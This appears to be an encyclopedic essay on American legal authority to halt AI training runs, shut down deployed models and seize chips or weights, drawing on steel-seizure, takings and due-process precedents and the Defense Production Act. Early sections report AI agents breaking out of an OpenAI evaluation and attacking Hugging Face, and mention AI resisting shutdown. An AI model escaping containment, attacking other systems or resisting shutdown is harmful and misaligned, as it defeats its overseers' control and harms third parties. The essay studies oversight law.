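# Emergency powers to halt AI training runs and seize hardware

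## What an emergency order would stop, and what it would seize

An emergency power over artificial intelligence (AI) lets officials halt the making or running of an AI system at once and give the company a hearing afterwards. American officials already hold comparable powers over aircraft, polluting factories and nuclear material. Whether they should have one for AI became a practical question in 2026. In June a Commerce Department order led the developer Anthropic to take two of its models offline. In July AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at another developer, OpenAI, and attacked a third company, Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion. Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that neither halt rested on a law about AI. The government used an export control, and Hugging Face used its own defences.

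### The run, the chips and the weights

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random, and a training run adjusts them. The computer repeatedly takes a stretch of text, predicts what comes next, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, this often takes weeks or months on thousands of chips working together. During the run, the developer saves copies of the partly trained weights, known as checkpoints, and can restart from any of them. Further rounds of training usually follow, which teach the model to do things like follow instructions or write software.

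The chips are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. They sit in data centres, large buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections between machines. They are the easiest part of the business for an official to get hold of. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three reasons: advanced training needs a great many chips, inspectors can detect and count them in such numbers, and the supply chain is concentrated. Most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are also in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

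Model weights are much harder to control than the hardware used to train them. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, come to about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. So once a run finishes, officials would have to control a file instead of a building full of machinery. Barnett concludes that a government serious about restraint most likely has to prevent the training of dangerous models, since containing them afterwards means watching every small cluster of chips that could run a copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier development, but the arithmetic holds whether or not one shares that aim. It assumes present methods, though, and Barnett acknowledges that the line between training and running a model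 may blur.

### Four kinds of order

Politicians tend to call all of this a "kill switch". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that nobody has made clear who would use it, what it would shut off and when. The phrase covers at least four acts, which affect different people and need different evidence.

Officials can suspend a training run. The developer stops the computation, keeps its checkpoints, and waits to hear whether it may resume. The great advantage of such an order is that it comes before there is a finished product to copy. But it is hard to support with evidence, because a half-trained model may have harmed no one. The case for stopping it is largely a forecast, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows what abilities a system will have before training has produced them. Suspending a run also doesn't affect models the company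 has already deployed.

An order to shut down a deployed system makes the operator stop inference, which is the running of a finished model, or cut off the system's users. Officials can usually point to something the system has done. The order leaves the weights intact and doesn't prevent the next training run. The June order was of this kind, since it dealt with access to finished models. The emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also applies to deployed systems, and the bill has no provision for halting a training run or seizing chips.

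The July attack came out of an internal evaluation that used a model OpenAI had not released. The evaluation was not a public service, and it was not obviously a training run either. A statute that named only public services and training runs would not clearly cover the internal tests developers run on their newest systems.

A third possibility is to immobilise the chips by cutting the power, disconnecting the network, or sealing the room and posting a guard. This does not require the developer's cooperation or an understanding of the software. But chips in a data centre often belong to a cloud company with many customers, and AI hardware may share a building with ordinary computing, so the order can also disrupt people who have nothing to do with the danger. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge a shutdown relatively straightforward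 while a system stays inside data centres, but doubt whether any method would work on one that has spread across personal computers.

Finally, officials can take custody of the weights, either by removing the file or by guarding it where it is. They might want to prevent further use, keep evidence, or protect the file from thieves. Holding a copy preserves evidence but does not necessarily prevent use or theft, because ordinary training already leaves copies of the weights on many machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has faced this problem on a smaller scale. In 2021 it ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that the Commission relied on the company's own sworn statement as proof of deletion. Such a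 statement may be enough for a photo app, but it provides little assurance for a model that officials believe could help someone build a weapon.

Current bills disagree on what should happen to a model's weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them, presumably so that investigators can study what went wrong. Under the much more sweeping bill that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. If a statute used only the word "seize," officials would have to choose between preservation and destruction during a crisis.

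The choice among the four acts depends on the emergency. An official worried about a half-trained model would want to suspend the run and guard the checkpoints, and might have no reason to touch the chips. If an AI were copying itself from server to server, the machines would matter most. Legally, an order to stop doing something leaves the owner in possession, whereas a requisition, a compulsory taking of property for public use, obliges the government to pay under the Fifth Amendment. An order to seal a data centre for six months falls somewhere between the two, and it is hard to say whether the government would have to pay.

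### Hearing first, or acting first

Regulators ordinarily hear arguments before they act. When a company applies for a licence, the agency studies the application and the company answers objections before the agency decides. Withdrawing a licence normally follows the same order. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to put matters right before it begins proceedings to take a licence away. The Act makes an exception where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise, and emergency powers rely on this exception and others like it.

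An immediately effective order binds at once and can be challenged later. The clearest example comes from aviation. In March 2019, within days of the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX and before anyone had established the cause of the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration barred the aircraft from American airspace, "effective immediately". Planes already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing. Perez finds powers to issue such orders in almost every field of safety regulation.

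Congress has not always let agencies issue emergency orders without going to court first, even when people are in immediate danger. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger may only warn the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can also go to court, but if a lawsuit is not practicable, it may issue its own binding order for up to sixty days.

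For AI, the issue is most acute under a law that forbids some kinds of training, such as the one proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new department had written rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Offenders could face up to twenty years in prison.

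Suppose a law of that type required a licence for every large run. Refusing a licence would stop only developers who apply before they start. Others might start without applying or understate the size of the run, and an approved run might begin to show abilities that nobody forecast. In each case the agency would find out while the chips were already computing. A three-month hearing could easily outlast the run, and the agency would then have to look for a file containing the trained model. Prison terms may deter developers, but a trial would come even later. A licensing law for AI would therefore also need a power to act before a hearing. The argument for such a power is stronger here than in most fields, because a factory can still be closed after a long hearing.

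Without licences, officials would have no settled rule for which training runs are allowed and no routine filings showing that a run exists. They would also lose the mildest emergency measure, suspending a permit, which California used against the driverless-taxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

Halting an activity before the danger is certain can also do harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", faulting the department for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez concludes that the costs of a halt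 can outlast the halt. An AI developer ordered to stop because of a mistaken forecast could face similar lasting costs, and it could not recover the lost months even if a later hearing ruled in its favor.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has a different objection, reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). He would prefer mandatory monitoring, arguing that AI systems do not yet seize computers for themselves and resist being switched off. This engineering argument leaves the legal question mostly unresolved, because someone still needs the authority to compel a company that can switch its system off but does not want to.

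### The parts of an emergency statute

In American emergency law, a statute usually grants a power, requires a finding or declaration before it can be used, and sets limits that bring it to an end. The Clean Air Act provision follows this pattern. It lets the regulator issue orders when there is evidence that pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". That evidence is the trigger, meaning the facts that officials must find before they may use the power. An order lapses after sixty days unless the regulator has gone to court.

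Congress has to grant the power, and vague wording may not be enough. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies the doctrine to AI and concludes that restricting access to models or the publication of weights would require Congress to give some agency explicit and unambiguous authority. An official who stretched an old statute to stop a training run would invite a lawsuit on this point.

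Emergency powers can be activated at two levels. Often an agency head only has to make a finding about one aircraft or one factory. Larger powers require an emergency declaration, a formal finding by the president or Congress that provides authority unavailable in ordinary times. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs most presidential declarations. It requires the president to name the statutes the declaration will activate, so a declaration creates no power by itself. If Congress has never passed a statute about training runs, declaring an AI emergency does not create one.

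Limits on emergency orders vary more. A declaration under the 1976 Act expires after one year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice, so the time limit is a weak check. The 737 MAX order had no end date, and the aircraft returned to service after each plane had received the repairs the regulator specified. For AI, the choice between a fixed end date and a condition for lifting the order matters a good deal. A fixed date may arrive before anyone understands the model, while a condition that nobody knows how to meet would make the suspension a ban. Courts also limit these orders by reviewing them, usually after they have taken effect.

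### The law in December 2026 and the cases that bear on it

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no statute for halting AI training or seizing AI hardware. In October, Perez found no American law specific to AI that confers power to halt even a system in operation. State AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September, the Senate blocked a separate bill that would have required developers to install a means of shutting their systems down. An older survey, LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, found several general-purpose statutes that might provide some of the needed authority, but concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing AI would almost certainly need new legislation.

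The evidence about how an emergency power would work therefore comes from related laws and from drafts. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills without a statute to rely on and lost in the Supreme Court, a case that marks the limit of what a president can do alone. The Defense Production Act is relevant to chips because it lets the government direct private industry and decide who gets scarce goods. In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress combined licences for a dangerous technology with a power to take the material back, which is the closest American parallel to custody over model weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the main example of a broad economic power that a president can use only after declaring a national emergency. The June 2026 order is relevant because it took frontier models offline under a legal authority meant for exports.

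The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a model bill that combines licensing with emergency powers, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not require licences. British and European lawmakers have approached shutdown powers from different legal traditions, and their texts give some idea of which features of the American drafts could have been different.

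## Constitutional limits: the steel seizure of 1952 and wartime takings

### Truman's order and the statutes he passed over

On 8 April 1952, a few hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger them. The company presidents stayed on as operating managers for the United States, but Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions. Truman set no end date, and Sawyer was to return each mill when he judged that national defence no longer required him to hold it.

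Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress did not act. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, and an appeals court put that order on hold the same day. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. That is very fast for a constitutional case, though some training runs would finish sooner.

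One of Truman's other options was the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which would have let him appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute outlasted the injunction, he would have had to report to Congress, which could then pass a special law. While drafting the Act, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in an emergency.

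The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president place a compulsory order for goods the armed forces needed and immediately seize the plant if the producer refused or failed to fill the order in time. The government did not try to use this procedure. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government take land and buildings only through ordinary condemnation, the court process by which a government buys property from an unwilling owner. The government's lawyers called that Act's seizure provisions "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman did use the Act's mediation provisions, which had postponed the strike by 99 days.

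Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In his view, command of the armed forces did not extend to taking over private businesses to settle a labour dispute at home. He wrote that the Founders had given the power to make laws "to the Congress alone in both good and bad times".

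The vote was six to three, but the majority agreed on less than Black's opinion suggests. As Fisher notes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a reference article on the case, only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. Justice Clark thought that a president has extensive power in a grave emergency, but he voted against Truman because Congress had prescribed procedures for this one. Justice Harold Burton expressly left open what a president could do in the face of an imminent invasion or threatened attack. The three dissenters, led by Chief Justice Fred Vinson, would have upheld the seizure. Vinson argued that Congress had voted tens of billions of dollars for weapons programmes that the president could not carry out without steel. So seven of the nine justices left at least some room for a president to act in an emergency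 without a specific statute.

### Seizing chips with and without Congress

The opinion that later courts have relied on most is Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* traces its influence from the Nixon era to the War on Terror. Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he doubted that isolated clauses of the Constitution could settle how much power a president has. He thought it depended largely on what Congress had done, and he grouped the possibilities under three headings:

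1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate. Judges presume that the act is valid, and the challenger has to persuade them otherwise.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the president and Congress may share authority. He expected the result to depend more on events than on abstract legal theory.
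3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had passed laws on when and how the government could seize industrial property, and Truman had followed none of them.

Suppose a president today, with no statute to rely on, sent marshals to remove the chips from a data centre. The government's lawyers would probably argue that Congress has never legislated on training runs, so the president is acting in Jackson's zone of twilight. The owner would answer that Congress has legislated on seizing property. It let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse, and it gave officials power to recapture nuclear material but created no equivalent for computing hardware.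 The owner seems to have the stronger argument, because the laws Jackson relied on dealt with seizing plants and property in general, and he did not require one about steel.

The owner might also cite failed bills, as Black cited the amendment rejected in 1947. That argument would be less convincing, because a senator could have opposed the shutdown bill that the Senate blocked in September 2026 and still want the government to be able to seize chips in a crisis.

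Even if a judge accepted that Congress had been silent, the government would still have to show that the emergency was grave enough. An AI system in the middle of an attack on the electricity grid would resemble a threatened attack, and Justice Burton left open whether the President could act in that situation. But a suspension order usually rests on a forecast about a half-trained model, which probably would not resemble such an attack.

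If a clear statute authorized the seizure, the owner could no longer argue that the president had made law alone. The owner would have to show that officials had exceeded the statute or that the statute violated a constitutional right. Even Black, who took the narrowest view of presidential power, wrote that Congress "can authorize the taking of private property for public use".

A president who goes beyond a statute takes a legal risk, because a law that grants one power can imply that the president lacks another. Clark took this lesson from *Little v. Barreme*, decided in 1804. Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions also covered ships coming from French ports, and the navy seized one called the *Flying Fish*. Chief Justice John Marshall thought that the president might have had the power to order such a seizure if Congress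 had passed no law, but that Congress had excluded it by authorising only seizures of ships on the way to France. Similarly, a law that let officials shut down deployed AI systems but did not mention training could leave a president who wanted to stop a training run in a weaker legal position than before the law passed.

### When the government has to pay

Douglas joined Black's opinion in the steel case and also argued that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay an owner just compensation, even for a seizure that lasts a week. He concluded that because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorise a seizure or make one lawful after the president has carried it out.

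Compensation also doesn't make a seizure lawful if nobody had authority to order it. The government told the U.S. Supreme Court that the steel companies should claim their losses later. The justices doubted that the companies could recover anything for an unlawful taking, and thought that much of the harm would be difficult or impossible to measure, so they upheld the injunction against the seizure. An AI company would also ask for an injunction, and could argue that the harm from lost time is just as hard to measure. If officials do have authority, the dispute is then about how much compensation the government owes, if any.

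In 1943 the U.S. government took over most of the nation's coal mines to avert a strike, and it held the Pewee Coal Company's mine from May to October. Officials required the managers to act as agents of the government, flew the American flag at every mine and put up placards reading "United States Property". In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking.

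The justices disagreed about what the government owed. The mine had lost $36,128.96 while the government held it, and a lower court had awarded $2,241.26, the part due to higher payments to miners during government control. Justice Hugo Black and three others would have held the government responsible for the losses of any business it chose to run. Justice Stanley Reed would have charged it only for losses it had caused. His vote was enough to uphold the award. The other four justices would have paid nothing, because the company had not shown that the seizure left it worse off than the strike would have.

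In October 1942 the War Production Board, which controlled scarce industrial materials, ordered all but the smallest gold mines to close. The owners had seven days to stop new digging and sixty days to stop everything except maintenance. The board wanted their equipment and skilled miners for copper and other metals needed for the war. It soon barred the owners from selling certain machinery without permission and told them to file an inventory. The order lasted until June 1945. The owners claimed compensation for the lost right to mine, and the government estimated that it could owe them thirty to sixty million dollars.

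In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it had closed during the war. The government had only stopped the owners from using scarce labour and equipment. It had not occupied or used the mines, and it had no need for the gold. Justice Burton, writing for the majority, added that temporary wartime restrictions on business are insignificant compared with the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the closure was a temporary taking that the government should have paid for.

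An order suspending a training run looks much more like the closing of the gold mines than the seizure of the coal mine. The developer keeps its chips and checkpoints. Depending on the order's terms, it may use the chips for other work, so the restriction could be lighter than the one on the gold mines. But Burton relied on the war in his reasoning, and the government might suspend training in peacetime. A court would then probably apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action.

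Owners rarely win under this test. The law firm Nossaman, in *Court Rejects Takings Claim Based on Temporary Prohibition of Mining*, describes a company that lost even though it did no mining for thirteen years, partly because of government restrictions and partly because of its own internal turmoil. The gold mine owners still had their gold in the ground in 1945, whereas an AI model that is a year late may have lost most of its commercial value. A developer could use this difference to strengthen its claim of economic harm, though it is hard to say whether that would be enough.

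Sealing a data centre is the hardest case, and the outcome could depend on how officials do it. If they order the owner to switch off the machines and then send inspectors to check, they have done little more than the War Production Board did. If they change the locks, post their own guards and keep the owner out, the owner can argue that the government has taken possession, as it did at the Pewee mine. The owner would also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a taking where California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day. The government would reply that the same judgment made exceptions for abating nuisances and for many health and safety inspections, and it is uncertain which side would win.

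If the government did have to pay, it would ordinarily owe the reasonable value of the business's use, which is how the U.S. Supreme Court has measured fair compensation for temporary possession. Justice Reed thought this figure unknowable for a working railroad. It should be easier to estimate for a data centre, because cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour and publish their prices.

Confiscating chips comes closest to an ordinary requisition. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court treated a federal demand for part of a raisin crop as a taking and held that movable goods have the same protection as land. In *United States v. New River Collieries Co.* (1923), it held that the government must pay the market price at the time and place of the taking. It also held that courts determine the amount, so Congress could not set a lower one by statute. At an assumed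 $30,000 a chip, the government would owe $3 billion for 100,000 chips.

Whether the government must pay also depends on why it confiscates the hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism* found few limits of this kind on what the government may do about foreign threats. The main exception was for private property that the government presses into military service away from the battlefield. Officials who took chips to run their own defence system would therefore almost certainly have to pay for them.

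If the government took the chips only to stop a dangerous use, it could cite the Caltex case, which concerned oil terminals in Manila that American army engineers destroyed as Japanese forces approached. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the property "was destroyed, not appropriated for subsequent use", according to the opinion reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. That ruling was also made in wartime. The government generally owes nothing for property that an owner forfeits by breaking the law, so a statute that made certain training illegal could considerably reduce the compensation owed.

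Model weights don't fit these categories well. If officials copy the file and leave the original, the owner can go on using the model. But the file is valuable partly because nobody else has it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property that the government can take by disclosing them. The government would presumably owe much less compensation for a copy it kept sealed than for one it used or showed to a competitor. If it took the only copy, a court would have to value an asset that has no regular market.

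### Acting before the hearing

The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. In the leading case on emergencies, Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company in October 1906 that 47 barrels of poultry were rotten and demanded them for destruction. The company refused, arguing that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for months and the city had plenty of time to hold a hearing. It also pointed out that destroying the barrels would destroy the evidence.

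In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials may seize and destroy food that is unfit to eat without a prior hearing, because it endangers the people who might eat it. The owner can get a hearing afterward by suing the inspectors for the value of the goods. The inspectors' opinion does not bind the jury, and they lose unless the jury finds that the food was unfit. Immunity rules have since made it harder to sue individual officials, so an owner today would depend more on whatever review Congress had written into the statute.

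When the company refused to hand over the barrels, the inspectors also stopped all goods from entering or leaving the warehouse, which held about two million dollars' worth on an average day. The Court did not rule on the stoppage because the company's lawyer did not press the complaint, but the justices remarked that it seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". Officials who closed an entire data centre to make one tenant surrender one set of model weights would be doing much the same thing.

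The law at issue in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) is closer to a modern emergency statute. It required federal officials to halt a surface mine immediately if an inspection revealed a danger to public health or safety, or a threat of serious and imminent environmental harm. Mine operators argued that they should have a hearing first, but the Supreme Court upheld the power. The statute defined the danger fairly specifically, and operators could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. An order generally lapsed after thirty days unless officials had held an informal hearing at or near the mine. Operators could also go to court.

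In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that American AI rules might provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that an AI developer would normally be entitled to a hearing before losing a licence, as drivers are in some circumstances. To decide how much process an owner is due, courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision along with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. Mark and Scher argue that uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous than diseased food, so a court would probably let officials revoke a licence first and hear the company afterwards.

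That seems right for a model that is already causing harm. It is less convincing for a training run, because the size of a feared disaster does not show how likely officials are to be wrong. A food inspector can open a barrel and a mine inspector can see an unstable slope, but an official judging a half-trained model may have only test results that experts read in different ways. The risk of a mistaken decision is therefore higher, and the government would need to provide stronger safeguards, such as a short time limit on the order and a quick hearing. Unlike poultry, weights can be copied, so officials can seal a copy for the hearing and have little excuse for destroying the evidence.

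### Entering the building

Officials can order a company to stop a training run by email, but to inspect or remove machines they have to enter the building. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, protects business premises as well as homes, and a right to seize property doesn't automatically include a right to enter. In *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), tax agents lawfully seized a company's cars from streets and other open areas without a warrant, but violated the Fourth Amendment when they entered its office without one.

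A warrant for a safety inspection is easier to get than one for a criminal search. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. They can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan, even without evidence of a violation there. Congress could set up a similar procedure for data centres and have a judge on call at night.

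Officials don't need a warrant in a true emergency. When the Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement to routine housing inspections in 1967, it said that prompt inspections without a warrant could continue in emergencies, and gave the Chicago poultry case as an example. This exception would probably cover an AI system that was attacking other computers from inside a building. If officials had been discussing a worry for three weeks, they would probably need a warrant, since they had time to ask a judge for one.

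Some industries, such as mining, have been closely regulated for so long that their owners can expect inspectors without warrants. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries and refused to add hotels. Data centres have no comparable history of regulation. A licensing law might eventually change that, and Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of the licence. A cautious drafter would still provide for warrants.

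### Whether stopping a model restricts speech

A developer could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and needed a licence under American export rules to publish its source code. A federal court held that the code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled, so the case binds no other court.

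Mark and Scher conclude from *Bernstein* and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students, whereas weights are up to a trillion numbers that serve as instructions to a machine and that nobody discusses one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it. This slightly overstates the precedent, since the panel expressed no opinion on object code because Bernstein's case did not involve any. The distinction between algorithms and weights is still sensible, but it rests more on reasoning than on precedent. When Mark and Scher wrote, in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech.

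Developers can reasonably reply that the whole function of a language model is to produce language, which a bridge does not do, even if its design may be partly expressive. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, and they note that it also protects listeners. So an order shutting down a chatbot might burden the speech of millions of users even if the weights had no protection.

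A law can burden speech and still be valid. If it singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces a less demanding standard. A law aimed at conduct that isn't expressive may not raise a First Amendment question at all. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books.

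Judges have often taken a similar approach to software. Mark and Scher point to courts that upheld restrictions on programs for unlocking encrypted DVDs, on files for making untraceable guns, and on exports of software that simulates nuclear reactions. Those courts disagreed about whether code is speech, but they upheld the restrictions because the government had a strong interest in regulating what the programs did. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which had some 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but held that Congress's concern about the collection of Americans' data was unrelated to the content of the videos and was sufficient to justify the law.

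An order to suspend a training run or switch off chips should be the easiest to defend against a free-speech challenge, because it stops a computation, and hardware is not speech. Taking custody of weights is probably also safe if officials only hold the file. Forbidding a developer to publish its weights or research is riskier, because that could be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, which it failed to do.

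The government did better in 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information. Mark and Scher warn that officials defending a ban on AI research would lack the kind of evidence available for nuclear weapons, because no AI system had yet caused comparable destruction. Officials can now cite a more concrete example, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it fell far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

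Courts treat licensing schemes more leniently if they include safeguards. According to Mark and Scher, the agency must have clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. They add that safety tests may also raise questions about content. A rule against models that break into computers regulates conduct, but one against models that explain how to make a biological weapon at least partly regulates what the model may say, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive because the Supreme Court has accepted preventing terrorism as a compelling interest without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

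Neutral wording would not make an order lawful if officials issued it because they disliked a developer's views. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that a regulator may not use its powers to punish or suppress views it dislikes. A developer that received a suspension order soon after criticising the government would certainly raise this argument, and officials could answer it much more easily if they had recorded their evidence of danger before signing the order.

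## The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to get weapons and materials from private industry quickly. Presidents now use it for much more than war. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), the Trump administration planned to spend up to $150 million under the Act to expand petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention.

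The Act gives the president power over chips and data centres, and most of its powers require no emergency declaration. But its purpose is to make sure the country can produce what it needs, whereas an official who wants to end a training run is trying to stop something from being produced.

### What the Act allows

Most of the Act's powers depend on the meaning of "national defense". In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy programmes. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes how Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would cripple national security, the economy or public health. Under federal guidance cited by LawAI, cyberattacks and terrorism are also grounds for using the Act's main powers.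 A president who feared that an AI system would attack the electricity grid could probably call that a matter of national defense.

Section 101 contains two of these powers. The first is to issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it before its other work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an order rated DX comes before one rated DO, and both come before ordinary commercial orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used such orders to get masks and ventilators delivered on the government's schedule.

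Section 101 also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The Commerce rules describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for expected defence orders. An allotment caps how much of a material, service or facility may go to a particular use. A directive orders a company to take or refrain from certain actions, and can require it to stop making a product or switch a facility to another purpose.

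A company can ask Commerce to adjust an order or grant an exemption, but normally has to comply while it waits for an answer. The Act sets no time limit on these orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys one faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine under section 103. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction under section 706.

Section 102 bans hoarding of materials that the president has publicly designated as scarce. Nobody may accumulate them "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption", or to resell them above the prevailing price. In March 2020 federal agents found about 192,000 respirator masks in the hands of a suspected hoarder in New York. The health department used the Act to order the owner to hand them over, and said it would pay their pre-pandemic market value. A president could designate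 AI chips as scarce, but the ban would rarely help stop a training run, because a developer that is training a model on its chips is using them for business.

Section 705 lets the government demand reports, issue subpoenas, and inspect records, premises and property. It may use these powers only to administer or enforce the Act, or to study what American industry can supply for defence. They could help officials find a training run before deciding what to do about it.

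Section 707 protects a company from liability for damages or penalties that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, if a cloud company cut off an AI developer because the government had taken over the cloud company's computing capacity, the developer could not recover damages from it for breach of contract. But Section 707 does not require the government to cover anyone's losses. The Supreme Court said so in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), when chemical companies that had made Agent Orange under the Act asked the government to reimburse them for their settlements with veterans.

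Companies can also agree to stop work. Section 708 gives them a defence against antitrust suits for actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use such an agreement to pause training or limit how fast their runs grow. The agreement would be of little use against a developer that refused to sign. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reports that Trump invoked the Section 708 procedure in June to speed up deliveries of weapons.

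### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

Title II of the 1950 Act also let the president requisition equipment, supplies and the materials needed to make or run them. He first had to find that the property was needed for national defence, that the need was immediate and no other source could meet it, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms.

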